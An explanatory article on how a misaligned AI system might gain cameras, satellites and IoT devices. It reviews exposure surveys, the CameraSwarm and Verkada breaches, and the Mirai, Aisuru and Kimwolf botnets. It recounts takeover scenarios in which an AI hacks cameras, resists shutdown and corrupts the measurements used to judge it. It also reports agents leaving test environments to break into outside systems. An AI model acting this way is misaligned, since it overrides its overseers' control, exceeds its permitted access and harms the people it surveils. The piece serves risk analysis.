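# Cameras, satellites and connected devices as resources for a misaligned AI system

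## What are sensor networks, and why might a misaligned AI want them?

A sensor network is a set of devices that observe the physical world and send what they record to other computers. Examples include the cameras around a shopping centre, satellites that photograph farmland, and doorbells and vacuum cleaners that stay connected to their manufacturer's servers. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might find these networks useful because they could let it observe the physical world, which software on a server can't do on its own. Some of the same devices could also supply computing power or a way to put pressure on people.

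### Cameras, satellites and everyday devices

A camera system usually has three parts: a camera, a recorder that stores the pictures, often in a back office, and a cloud service. The cloud service, which many manufacturers provide, is a set of servers that lets the owner watch from a phone. Older closed-circuit television kept its pictures on a private cable. In *Connected cameras*, an article for the French data protection regulator CNIL, Chatellier (2026) points out that intruders have used cameras that send images over the internet, not closed-circuit ones, for military surveillance.

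The cloud service is the easiest part to forget because the owner never sees it, but one set of servers can handle devices in thousands of homes. Chatellier retells the story of an engineer who wanted to steer his own robot vacuum cleaner with a video game controller. While working out how it communicated with remote servers, he accidentally gained access to live video and audio from nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries, all through a single flaw that no longer exists.

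Satellite images reach their users through a longer chain, called the satellite imagery pipeline. A satellite photographs a strip of ground and sends the data by radio to a ground station. Computers then correct the picture for viewing angle and haze, fit it to a map and file it in an archive, from which customers such as farmers, insurers and armies order what they need. Far fewer organisations own satellites than own cameras, but much of the imagery is for sale, and the European Union gives away the images from its Sentinel satellites. A satellite covers whole regions from above, while street cameras, as Chatellier notes, look sideways at building entrances, junctions, passing vehicles and guards.

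The third kind of network consists of Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are everyday objects with a computer and a network connection, such as routers, TV boxes and smart speakers. Internet-connected cameras are also IoT devices, so the categories overlap.

Market researchers agree fairly closely on how many IoT devices there are. IoT Analytics estimated 21.1 billion at the end of 2025. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives almost the same figure, and *IoT connections outlook*, from the network equipment maker Ericsson, gives 22.3 billion. Their forecasts differ more. Ericsson expects 47.1 billion connections in 2031, while Transforma Insights expects 48 billion only in 2035. All of these figures come from market models, not a census, so the agreement on the present may partly reflect shared assumptions.

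Most of those 21 billion devices cannot capture images. Transforma Insights expects the largest groups in 2035 to be inventory devices (mainly electronic shelf labels) and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. Consumer devices make up almost 60% of today's total. About four-fifths of all connections use short-range radio such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so these devices often reach the internet through a router or hub.

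The best current estimate of the number of internet-connected cameras is 1.2 billion. It comes from the security consultancy S-RM, and Michaels, Peled and Czerny (2026) reported it in the Wall Street Journal in *Video Cameras Are Everywhere—and Now They Are Being Hacked for War*. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts the same number of installed surveillance cameras in 2030. This does little to confirm the estimate, because the Journal's reporters include doorbells and baby monitors, which a forecast for the commercial surveillance market may well leave out. The evidence is only precise enough to suggest that there are around a billion connected cameras, which would be roughly one in twenty IoT devices.

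### Exposed, vulnerable, compromised

Early in 2026, during the American and Israeli bombing of Iran, a poultry farmer in northern Israel opened the app for the webcam outside his coop and found that its language had changed to Arabic. Israel's National Cyber Directorate established that hackers controlled the camera. According to Michaels and colleagues, the hackers wanted it because it had a line of sight to Israeli forces moving along the border with Lebanon.

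A camera like that can be exposed, vulnerable or compromised, and news reports often confuse the three. It is exposed if strangers can reach it over the internet, for instance if anyone with its address can see a login page, even if they can't log in. It is vulnerable if it has a known weakness that would let a stranger in, such as a factory password that the owner never changed. It is compromised once someone other than the owner controls it, as happened at the coop.

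These conditions do not always occur in order. A camera with a weak password may sit behind a home router that keeps strangers from reaching it. The vacuum cleaners leaked pictures through remote servers, so a search for exposed devices in people's homes could have missed the problem. Some cameras are openly accessible, so a stranger can watch without taking control of anything. The security company Bitsight found open cameras that showed front doors, living rooms, office whiteboards and, in one case, a room in a data centre. It also found people on criminal forums discussing how to abuse such cameras, and some selling access to them. The number of cameras under someone else's control may therefore be lower or higher than the number exposed.

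### Why information and resources help with almost any goal

Cameras provide situational awareness, a phrase with two meanings. Soldiers and emergency services use it to mean knowledge of what is happening in the physical world, such as where people are and which roads are clear. In AI safety, it often means a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as whether it is being tested or working for real users. Sensors mainly provide the first kind, but they can also provide the second. For example, a model that could watch the room housing its own servers through a data centre camera would learn something about both the world and itself.

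An AI system might seek such knowledge without being curious or malicious. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers took steps to prevent it, because both help with nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". He argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals in a wide range of situations, including staying in operation, improving their own thinking and gaining resources. In this argument, "wanting" something means only acting to get it because it helps achieve a goal, as a chess program moves to control the centre of the board.

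Decision theory comes close to proving that information is useful whatever an agent's goal. Suppose an agent picks whichever action *a* has the highest expected utility, where utility *U* measures how well its goal is met. If it must choose without further information, it gets max E[*U*(*a*)], the best average result from any single action. If it first sees a signal *s*, it can pick the best action for each signal, and on average it gets E[max E[*U*(*a*) | *s*]]. The second quantity is never smaller, because the agent can always ignore the signal. The statistician I. J. Good published this result in 1967. For example, suppose a van must cross a river by one of two bridges, and one of them, equally likely to be either, is closed. Without a camera, the driver picks the open bridge half the time. With a camera on either bridge, the driver always picks the open one. The camera helps whatever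 the van is carrying, because the result doesn't depend on which goal *U* measures.

However, the proof assumes that getting the information takes no effort or resources, that the agent reasons well, and that nobody reacts to the watching. A break-in violates most of these conditions, because hacking a camera takes effort and can give the hacker away, as it did at the coop. An AI system whose plans depended on staying unnoticed might do better to leave a camera alone. Bostrom acknowledged that not every kind of knowledge helps every agent.

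"Almost any goal" here means almost any large, open-ended goal, because a system that summarises one document and stops gains nothing from a traffic camera. Whether training produces systems that hold such goals steadily, for weeks and despite their safety training, is an empirical question that Omohundro and Bostrom could not settle by reasoning alone. Their argument is a good reason to expect that a determined misaligned system would value sensors, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely such a system is.

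### Sensors in the takeover scenarios

Of the scenarios researchers have imagined for such a system, the one that makes most use of sensors comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. In 2023 he sketched four ways an imagined AI system of 2030 could cause a catastrophe. The system can hack better and think five times faster than people, and it can copy itself. In the first sketch, training has left it with a drive to gather information. A user asks it to collect everything it can find about physics and leaves it running in a loop for weeks. As the model continues the pattern of its own past outputs, the drive comes to outweigh its safety training. To gather information faster, it breaks into other computers and runs thousands of copies of itself on them. It also breaks into surveillance cameras and messaging servers, simply because they contain information.

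The system in Steinhardt's story turns hostile only when it works out that people will eventually notice and shut it down, which would end the gathering. To prevent that, it disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems. It also starts using the cameras against people. With mass surveillance, quick thinking and memory shared across its copies, it can respond to human plans faster than people can make them. The cameras were at first part of the system's goal, and neither the system nor any person planned for them to become a weapon.

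In another of his scenarios, an AI system that runs a company designs cheap domestic robots with a backdoor, and hundreds of millions of people buy them, so nobody needs to hack into their homes.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems already operate factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. People gave them these roles because they were useful, so they would control many of the sensors from the outset. Christiano also gives a reason for such systems to tamper with measurements as well as read them. If developers train a system on the measured results of its actions, corrupting the measurement can earn as much reward as doing the job. His examples are software tests, logs and servers, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to a camera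 that a manager uses to check on a warehouse.

The main reason to doubt these scenarios is that they are stories. Steinhardt's first sketch requires an AI to have an unintended drive that survives safety training, break into systems on a large scale, and make sense of millions of feeds, all without being stopped in time. Nobody has tested those steps together. A scenario with many steps can also be unlikely even if each step is likely. Five independent steps with a 70% chance each would all succeed only about 17% of the time. Steinhardt called none of his four scenarios individually likely, put the chance that "something like" each was possible at between 3% and 20%, and ranked the information-gathering scenario third. The engineers he consulted thought that running a large model across hacked home computers would be about a thousand times less efficient.

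Christiano placed his own talk on the "crazier end", but he answered the fragile-chain objection by saying that some risk remains even if almost any element of the story is removed, because the elements make matters worse without being strictly necessary. That seems right about takeover in general, but it is less helpful for judging how much sensors matter, since it implies that an AI system might manage without them.

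### Three routes to a sensor

An AI system could gain access to someone else's sensor by breaking in, using one that is already open, buying access, or being given access by the owner.

People often break into sensor networks. Criminals did so on a huge scale with the Mirai botnet in 2016, and Israeli intelligence reportedly watched Tehran through the city's traffic cameras. As of early December 2026, no misaligned AI system is publicly known to have broken into a sensor network on its own initiative.

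The closest incidents involve ordinary computer systems. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, July 2026) describes how an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, in pursuit of its assigned task. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers British tests in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions. The tests had permissive rules and involved real external systems. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to. These cases make it hard to argue that AI agents enter other people's systems only when instructed, but they do not amount to a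 long-term plan to watch anyone.

It is debatable how reassuring the lack of a known sensor case is. The Israeli farmer noticed his intruders because they changed the language setting, and more careful intruders might have gone unnoticed.

An AI system could use some sensor networks without hacking into them. Unprotected cameras stream to anyone who finds them, and satellite companies sell images. The system would need an internet connection and, for the satellite images, money and an account.

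The most common way for a misaligned AI system to gain access to a sensor network may be for the owner to grant it. In 2023, an analyst at ABI Research described surveillance cameras that gather data and raise alerts "without human intervention". A business that wants this has to connect its cameras to software that interprets the images. If that software is a misaligned AI system, a stronger camera password will not keep it out, because the owner has already given it access.

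## How many security cameras can strangers reach?

Without an owner's permission, an AI system can only use cameras that strangers can reach. Most of the evidence on how many such cameras exist comes from internet-wide scans. In the best-known scan, in 2025, Bitsight found more than 40,000 cameras that anyone could watch live without a password. If the world has about 1.2 billion connected cameras, that is one in 30,000. An intruder could get into far more, because some of the biggest known break-ins involved password-protected cameras, which a scan for open cameras leaves out.

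### How a scan counts cameras

A device connected directly to the internet has a numerical address. There are about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common kind, few enough for a computer to send a short message to each one and record which ones reply. The reply often helps identify the device, for example by including a login page with the manufacturer's name. Researchers can then request a picture from a camera without giving a password, and they count the camera as open if it sends the picture.

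*Internet-Exposed RTSP* (2026), a study by the Dutch internet-mapping company Modat, measures how many live video streams can be viewed without a password. RTSP, the Real Time Streaming Protocol, is a standard way of sending live video. In March 2026, Modat found 973,819 RTSP services that answered its scan. When it checked them, it could still reach 854,997. Of those, 477,539 had a video stream that it could decode, and only 8,074, or 0.83% of the original total, delivered a picture without a password.

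Even the figure of 8,074 counts feeds rather than cameras. One address carried 358 of them, almost certainly from a single recorder in a shop, and some were duplicates. Only about 4% of the 973,819 services identified their product, and more than a third of those were streaming software or media servers.

Publicity about scans can blur these distinctions. In its June 2026 press release, Modat mentions 797,153 machines with "an open stream" alongside a manufacturer's login page. In the study, this figure covers machines that run any RTSP service beside such a page, whether or not it asks for a password. The machines come from a wider set of 3.36 million services, and Modat had confirmed responses from fewer than a third of that set. The number of feeds it found to be open is about a hundred times smaller.

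Scans miss most of the world's cameras. Home routers hide many of them, because the devices in a home usually share the router's address and the router normally discards messages that no device asked for. Cameras that work through their maker's cloud service are also hidden, since they connect outwards to the maker's servers and don't need to accept incoming connections. There are far too many IPv6 addresses to try one by one. Researchers can also check the wrong port, because a device may offer video on any of thousands. Of the services Modat found, 44% were not on the standard port.

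Other errors push the count up. Security researchers set up decoys that imitate poorly protected devices to study intruders, and a scan can mistake these for real cameras. Modat does not mention removing any. Bitsight acknowledges that some people stream beaches and birdhouses to the public on purpose, and its count of 40,000 presumably includes some of their cameras.

### Surveys of open cameras

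Bitsight scanned the whole internet for two types of camera. According to SecurityWeek's *40,000 Security Cameras Exposed to Remote Hacking*, one type sends its pictures the way a website does and is common in homes and small offices. The other uses the Real-Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP) and is more common in professional surveillance. Some of the cameras were completely open, while others had a login page but gave still images to anyone who requested them in the right way.

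Bitsight's researchers did not try any passwords. One of them, João Cruz, said in 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet* that he firmly believed their count would have been higher if they had. He also thought it practically impossible to know the real number of exposed cameras, because there are so many brands and models and each needs a different check.

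About 14,000 of the open cameras were in the United States and 7,000 in Japan. Austria, Czechia and South Korea had roughly 2,000 each. Telecommunications accounted for 79% of the cameras, mainly because home cameras use internet addresses that belong to the provider. Among the rest, technology companies had 28.4%, media and entertainment 19.6%, utilities 11.9% (about 1,000 cameras) and education 10.6%. Cruz was most concerned about hospital and clinic cameras that showed patients.

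An earlier Bitsight survey, published in 2023, can't show whether the problem has grown because it counted organisations rather than cameras. In *Bitsight identifies thousands of organizations using Internet-facing and exposed webcams*, Umbelino, Martins and Stone studied hundreds of thousands of organisations and found that nearly 3% had at least one video or audio device facing the internet. Of these, 9% had a device that let outsiders watch or listen, or about one in 370 of all the organisations studied. Among schools and other educational organisations with internet-facing devices, nearly one in four had a device that let outsiders watch or listen.

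Bitsight had no matching earlier count to compare with when it wrote in 2025 that the situation "hasn't gotten any better". The one improvement Cruz saw was that the oldest and least secure systems seemed to be disappearing as they broke down or people replaced them.

The most comparable count from 2026 is lower. Zukas (2026), in *Nearly 22,000 Live Cameras With No Login Required*, found 21,786 open feeds in May. Zukas counted the cameras from which a public index of connected devices had already captured a picture, rather than running a new scan. The total is about half of Bitsight's, but this is weak evidence that the number of open cameras has halved. Zukas's figures imply about 4,100 open cameras in Japan, down from 7,000, and about 3,700 in the United States, down from 14,000. A difference in search methods seems a more likely explanation than American owners securing three-quarters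 of their open cameras in a year.

For RTSP alone, the two 2026 surveys agree quite well. Zukas found 9,746 open feeds, and Modat had found 8,074 two months earlier.

All these companies gain from public concern about exposed cameras. Bitsight sells a service that checks organisations for exposure, and Zukas wrote for Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. Their commercial interest is a reason to distrust their wording more than their counts. All the surveys put the number of open cameras in the thousands or tens of thousands, a small fraction of the cameras in the world.

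Some types of camera are much more likely to be open than others. In Zukas's data, 0.06% of reachable cameras from Hikvision, one of the two largest manufacturers, were open. The figure was 27% for one class of cheap recorder and 46% for an old webcam program. Hikvision and its main rival, Dahua, now make new owners set a password before using the camera.

The share of cameras that are open also depends on which cameras are counted. Zukas counted more than three million cameras that strangers could reach over the internet, most of them with a login page. About one in 140 of those was open, compared with Bitsight's one in 30,000 of all connected cameras. Bitsight's rate is the better guide to whether an AI system could watch a particular place without breaking in. At that rate, about nine in ten towns with 3,000 cameras would have no open ones, although open cameras are not spread evenly.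 Modat found 16% of its open feeds in Iran. A system that could use footage from anywhere would have tens of thousands of feeds to choose from.

### Cameras with a password but little protection

In July 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted the cameras in 35 European countries that strangers could reach. The country figures in its *Inside Russia’s Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign* add up to about 1.05 million. More than 87,000 of these cameras, about one in 12, were on machines that appeared to have an unrepaired flaw intruders were already known to exploit.

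The flaw was sometimes in software other than the camera's own. In the Netherlands, almost 2,000 machines had a flaw of this kind, but a search limited to camera software found only 541 cases. If the same ratio held across Europe, the European total would fall to about 24,000. Censys prefers the broader count because an intruder who gets into one program can often take over the whole machine.

Adding the 87,000 to Bitsight's 40,000 open cameras gives about 127,000, or roughly one in 9,400 of the world's cameras. With the narrower estimate, the share is one in 19,000. The sum is crude. It may count some cameras twice, but it also leaves some out, because one of the counts covers only Europe and Censys excluded flaws not yet reported as exploited and cameras with weak passwords.

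The biggest gap in the surveys is the number of cameras with weak passwords. Researchers can't count these from outside without trying to log in, which Zukas considers unauthorised access. Some people have guessed instead. In Security Magazine, an executive at the security company Viakoo said that if there were a billion cameras and just 1% were exploitable, that would be 10 million, but the 1% was hypothetical.

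Better evidence comes from intruders who were caught or careless. *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes one operator who compromised more than 14,500 devices, mostly Dahua cameras, in 35 days in June and July 2026. The operator accidentally left 2,616 working files on a server that anyone could read, so the figures come largely from the intruder's own records rather than from a scan-based estimate.

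Weak passwords accounted for 12,324 of the devices, or 85%. Another 1,923 had unpatched flaws that had been public since 2021. The operator reached the remaining 283, all cameras, through Dahua's cloud service. Hunt.io's report attributes the campaign's scale mainly to cameras that don't require a password, but its evidence for this comes from the cloud route, which accounted for only 2% of the devices.

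One of the weak passwords was unusual but turned up on 11 different cameras, which suggests that an installer, rather than the owners, had set it for many customers. The operator left a hidden account on nearly 1,900 cameras. The account keeps working after the owner changes the password and, on most models, even after a factory reset.

Most of the guessing failed. In one evening, the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 addresses three times, getting into none of them on the first attempt, 0.04% on the second and 0.38% on the third. More than a third of the 24 runs in the recovered logs yielded no cameras. The campaign could still succeed because each attempt took little effort and there were so many cameras to try.

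The operator had assembled the tools from the work of at least six other developers. This matters for an AI system because compromising thousands of cameras took no original research. According to SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia*, Hunt.io did not establish what the operator wanted the cameras for, but thinks with moderate confidence that the tools were meant for handing access to someone else.

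CameraSwarm also shows that a survey of open cameras can mislead. One person or group had taken over thousands of Dahua cameras within weeks of Zukas's survey, which found that they were "effectively never open". A buyer who relied on that survey would have thought them among the safest available.

A South Korean case was about eight times larger. In November 2025, South Korea's National Police Agency announced the arrest of four people suspected of hacking about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. According to the police, the suspects worked separately and exploited simple passwords, and some sold sexual footage from the cameras. Bitsight had found only about 2,000 open cameras in South Korea that year. If most of the hacked cameras were in the country, the police figure is about 60 times higher. Bitsight counted cameras at one point in time, while the suspects hacked theirs over time,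 but that difference alone can't explain so large a gap.

Newer products have the problem too. *가정용 홈캠, 사생활 유출 취약점 확인* (roughly, "Privacy-leaking flaws confirmed in home cameras"; Hong, November 2026) reported security flaws in 10 home camera products sold in South Korea. Some of the flaws could let an intruder watch the inside of a home.

### When one break-in reaches every camera

The 283 cameras that the CameraSwarm operator reached through Dahua's cloud service were a small part of the total, but a scan of internet addresses could not have found them. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported in October that Ukraine's computer emergency response team had found intruders apparently using the same service. The service can connect strangers even to cameras behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted traffic. The team did not say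 how many cameras were involved.

In those cases, the intruders had to get into each camera separately. A break-in at the company that runs the cloud service can open all its customers' cameras at once, as happened in March 2021 to Verkada, an American company that sells cameras to businesses and manages them from its own servers. According to Verkada's *Security Update* (2021), the attackers got in through a server that its support staff used to maintain customers' cameras in bulk. Elisa Costante, a security expert quoted by Fortune (2021), found it worrying that the attack was unsophisticated and simply used valid login details.

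The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that the hacker had access to more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada's *Summary* of the incident says that the attackers accessed cameras and viewed video or images belonging to 97 customers, and the company later said that it had 6,000 customers at the time. The figures are compatible, because the FTC counted the cameras that the hacker could have watched, while Verkada counted the customers whose cameras the attackers did watch. The FTC's figure is more useful for judging what a misaligned AI system might gain, because software might be able to look through far more footage in a day than a few people could.

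The FTC also alleged that Verkada had failed to require strong passwords, encrypt customer data properly or secure its network. Verkada settled the case but disputes the allegations.

Cloudflare was one of the customers affected, and its *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* dates the first unauthorised access to 14:51 UTC on 8 March. Within 10 hours, the intruders were running a command on one of Cloudflare's cameras in San Francisco, and soon afterwards they downloaded archived video from its front door and lift. A reporter contacted Cloudflare 27 hours after the intrusion began, and Verkada says it had secured all customer systems about two hours later. The intruders were not trying to stay hidden, as someone was soon claiming access on Twitter, and a more careful intruder might have kept access for much longer.

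A shared service creates a different kind of risk because one break-in can expose every camera that depends on it. Suppose each of 150,000 cameras has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, intruders will get about 1,500 cameras a year, and almost always between 1,400 and 1,600. If all the cameras instead depend on one service with a 1% yearly chance of a complete break-in, the long-run average is the same, but intruders will get all 150,000 cameras in about one year out of 100 and none in the other years.

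Someone spying on a single household would have the same 1% chance either way. An AI system that wanted to follow people across a city would be much better off with the central service, because it would need many cameras at once. Real stand-alone cameras fall in between, since thousands may share a factory password or the same flaw.

A central service may also include tools for analysing footage. Fortune reported that Verkada's software let customers track people by face, clothing colour and likely gender, although not all customers used the face recognition. An intruder who breaks into separate cameras has to supply such tools and work out where each camera is.

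Owners of different camera brands may not know that they depend on the same company. *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* (Underhill, 2026) describes flaws linked to Meari Technology, which supplies the hardware, apps and cloud service for more than 300 brands. Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer who had stumbled on the robot vacuum cleaners, documented the problem. The technology news site Digitec gives his figure as 1.1 million devices that outsiders could access, in 118 countries. That is about 27 times the number that Bitsight found open worldwide. There is no comparable count of cameras that intruders actually viewed.

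A clear security advantage of central services is that the company can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Verkada shut the attackers out of all its customers' systems in just over a day. Thousands of owners would have to find out that something was wrong before they could secure the 12,324 devices with weak passwords in CameraSwarm.

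## What did the Mirai botnet show, and what followed it?

Intruders were exploiting weak camera passwords long before CameraSwarm. In August 2016, a program called Mirai began logging in to cameras, video recorders and home routers around the world, and within 20 hours it controlled nearly 65,000 of them. They formed a botnet, a group of compromised devices that one operator directs together. Mirai is strong evidence that someone can take over hundreds of thousands of devices with simple tools, but much weaker evidence about surveillance, because its operators used the cameras to send junk traffic and had no known interest in the pictures.

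### How large Mirai grew

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed the botnet's first seven months from several kinds of evidence. The most important was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that researchers use only to record incoming traffic. Mirai looked for new victims by contacting addresses at random, so the telescope should have received roughly one in 900 of its messages. Those messages also had an unusual numerical pattern, which appeared 116 billion times in the data, compared with about 86 times expected by chance.

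Those messages came from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the number of devices Mirai had at its peak. Internet providers often give home customers a new address, so one camera can appear under many addresses over several months. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, the researchers counted only devices that were searching for victims at the start of each hour.

Other sources provided data that the network telescope couldn't record. Internet scans helped identify the infected devices, and decoys collected copies of the program. Another decoy posed as an infected device and recorded the operators' commands. Companies that dealt with the attacks supplied lists of the addresses involved. In two samples from attacks on one website, 96% of the addresses matched devices the telescope had recorded.

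Mirai started from a single address on 1 August. It had infected 834 devices after one minute, 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The researchers measured an early doubling time of 75 minutes, which can't have lasted long, since it would have produced hundreds of millions of infections within 20 hours. Even at that early pace, Mirai spread more slowly than Code Red and Blaster, two programs that spread between ordinary computers in the early 2000s and doubled every 37 and 9 minutes respectively. The researchers suggest that the devices' limited power, the need to guess passwords or a bottleneck in the operators' servers may have slowed Mirai.

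In September 2016, the Mirai botnet stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version began to exploit a flaw in home routers. By late February 2017, it had shrunk to roughly 100,000. Deutsche Telekom quickly repaired its customers' routers, which probably explains much of the fall from the peak. Other network operators may have acted too. On Telefónica Colombia's network, infected devices fell from about 39,000 to about 600.

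### How many were cameras, and where

Early news reports described Mirai as mainly a botnet of cameras and recorders. Antonakakis and colleagues could not give a single figure for these devices' share of the botnet. They examined infected devices' replies to scans of five common internet services, and the share varied widely by service. Cameras and recorders, counted together, sent 36.8% of the replies from encrypted web pages, 9.4% from an old remote-login service and 0.4% from a file-transfer service. They were not among the main types identified on the other two services.

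For every service, about half or more of the replies came from devices of unknown type. Among the rest, cameras and recorders accounted for 84% for web pages, 35% for remote login and under 1% for file transfer. It is safer to conclude, as the researchers did more broadly, that cameras, recorders and home routers together made up most of the devices they could identify.

On 21 September 2016, Brazil had 15% of the infected devices, Colombia 14% and Vietnam 12.5%. These figures cover devices of every type, because the researchers did not count cameras by country. Before Mirai, Colombia had only 1.7% of the world's devices with the remote-login service that Mirai first attacked, so its share of the infections was about eight times its share of those devices. China had 22.5% of those devices but only 6.5% of the infections. The researchers suspect that the difference reflects which manufacturers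 sold well in each region. If so, the brands of camera in a city affected its exposure more than the number of cameras did.

### Why such a simple program worked

The published version of Mirai contained 62 username and password combinations, many of them factory settings for particular cameras, recorders and routers. Manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same password, and many owners never changed it.

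The devices Mirai infected also accepted logins from anywhere on the internet. Many had no automatic updates, so their manufacturers couldn't fix them quickly. The researchers contrast this with phones and desktop computers, where a few security-conscious companies control the most sensitive software and send out fixes automatically.

Owners had little reason to suspect an infection. Most of these devices had no screen to display a warning, and when they searched for other devices to infect, most appeared to use less than 250 bytes a second, far too little to slow down a home connection. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the program could return. Reinfection is still a problem. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, that even cleaned devices usually fall to another botnet "within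 minutes of being plugged back in".

The owners and manufacturers, who were best placed to fix the devices, were also little harmed by the attacks. Mirai flooded websites with traffic, but the owners' cameras still worked and the manufacturers had already sold them. Someone spying through a camera would harm its owner directly, but the owner could demand a repair only after discovering the spying.

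Some manufacturers may not know which software they are selling. Censys' 2026 review, *Mirai and Its Heirs*, traces part of the problem to chip makers, which supply ready-made software with their chips. A camera company adds its own features and brand, and may never update the chip maker's software. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server program that its developers discontinued in 2005. More than 82,000 of them had a Wi-Fi camera. Owners generally can't replace Boa, because manufacturers ship all of a device's software as a single locked package.

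### Traffic, not pictures

The people who built Mirai wanted to make money from Minecraft, a video game that people often play on privately run servers. Two of them had a company that sold server owners protection against floods of junk traffic. With a third man, they used the botnet to flood servers so that the owners would buy the protection. They also rented out parts of the botnet, and some customers used them to disguise the source of fake ad clicks. All three men pleaded guilty.

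The floods also hit targets outside Minecraft. In September 2016, one knocked KrebsOnSecurity offline for nearly four days. In October, a different operator attacked Dyn, a company whose servers helped people's computers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The intended target was probably the PlayStation gaming network, which depended on Dyn. Over five months, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded orders for 15,194 attacks. They mentioned extortion through cameras only as something future botnets might try.

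Mirai is limited evidence about spying, because its operators used devices to flood targets with traffic, and any connected device can add to a flood wherever it is. Unlike them, someone who wants to watch a street needs a camera on that street, pointing the right way, and then has to find, store and interpret the pictures.

Mirai is better evidence about the first step, gaining control of many cameras at once, because whoever controls a camera's software can probably access its images too. As in CameraSwarm, this step took no exceptional ability. A misaligned AI system attempting it would have competitors, though. Mirai shut down rival programs on the devices it infected, and its operators fought one another. Of the 484 control servers the researchers tracked, 47 were attacked by Mirai botnets.

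### Aisuru and Kimwolf

One of Mirai's creators published its source code at the end of September 2016. By February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many separate operators were using the code. Operators often did not need to modify it. The group behind the attack on Dyn made no changes that the researchers could detect, yet its botnet appeared to be the largest. Another group kept adding passwords to its version, but its botnet ranked only 19th.

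Nine years later, the operators of a botnet called Aisuru were still using parts of Mirai's code. KrebsOnSecurity put Aisuru's size in October 2025 at about 300,000 devices, mostly home routers, cameras and recorders. That was roughly as many as Mirai had in September 2016, but Aisuru's operators produced a flood of traffic about 47 times as large as the one that knocked the news site offline.

Aisuru also grew in a way that strong passwords would not have prevented. According to *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), a report by the Chinese security team XLab, a member of the group behind the botnet broke into the server that supplied updates for Totolink routers in April 2025. Routers that fetched an update could receive Aisuru's software, and the botnet soon passed 100,000 devices. XLab heard this from an anonymous informant, but its own records of the group's servers and attacks fitted the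 account. Automatic updates would have helped many of Mirai's victims, but like Verkada's central service, they also let an intruder reach every device from a single place.

Kimwolf, a botnet that researchers began tracking in October 2025, was several times larger than Mirai. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the security company Synthient had found more than two million infected devices, concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. Two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security. As with Mirai, counting IP addresses would have overstated the botnet's size. According to SecurityWeek, Synthient counted roughly 12 million addresses a week, or about six for every infected device.

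Many of these TV boxes were behind home routers, which would have kept Mirai out. Kimwolf's operators reached them through a residential proxy service. Such services sell access to other people's home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. The software that shares the connection often comes hidden in a phone app or preinstalled on a TV box, and the household may not know about it. The largest of these services had failed to stop its customers from connecting to devices inside those homes. It has since fixed this, according to Synthient's founder.

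Cheap TV boxes are a real, less dramatic counterpart to the backdoored robots in Steinhardt's scenario. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) describes boxes costing about $30 that join a proxy network as soon as the buyer plugs them in. The article cites estimates that the proxy business has grown in five years from less than $100 million a year to $2–3 billion. It attributes the growth largely to AI companies, which use home connections to collect training data from websites that try to block them. If that is right, the AI industry is already helping to pay for compromised devices, though no AI system intended this.

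Kimwolf's size is a poor guide to how many cameras its operators controlled. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* put the combined size of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets at more than three million devices in March 2026. It gave recorders, web cameras and routers as examples, but about 1.3 million of the devices were probably TV boxes, based on Synthient's figures. Kimwolf's operators made money by selling attacks, proxy connections and app installations, none of which requires a camera.

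### State-linked networks

Hackers who work for governments have used the same kinds of device more quietly. The FBI's *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024) describes how Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with links to the government, ran a botnet using a customised version of Mirai. In June 2024, the botnet had more than 260,000 devices, with 47.9% in the United States, 8.0% in Vietnam and 7.2% in Germany. The operators' database listed 1.2 million devices, including ones they no longer controlled. The FBI thought manufacturers probably still supported many of the devices in the botnet, so replacing outdated equipment would have solved only part of the problem.

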